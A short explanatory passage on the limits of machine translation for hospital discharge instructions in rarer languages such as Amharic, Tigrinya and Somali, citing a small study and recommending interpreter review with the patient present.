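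In rarer languages, though, a machine translation without human review might be little more useful to patients than the English original. Jue (2026), an emergency doctor in Seattle, had hospital translators work from the output of ChatGPT and Google Translate without seeing the English. In Amharic, Tigrinya and Somali, the translators found nonsensical phrases and invented words. The experiment was small, and Jue gives no error rates.

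If the hospital doesn't send the discharge instructions to professional translators, she recommends that an interpreter go through them by phone or video with the patient present. No translator has to produce a written page overnight, and the patient can ask questions. The patient still goes home without a text she can read, so a hospital might let her record the conversation on her phone.
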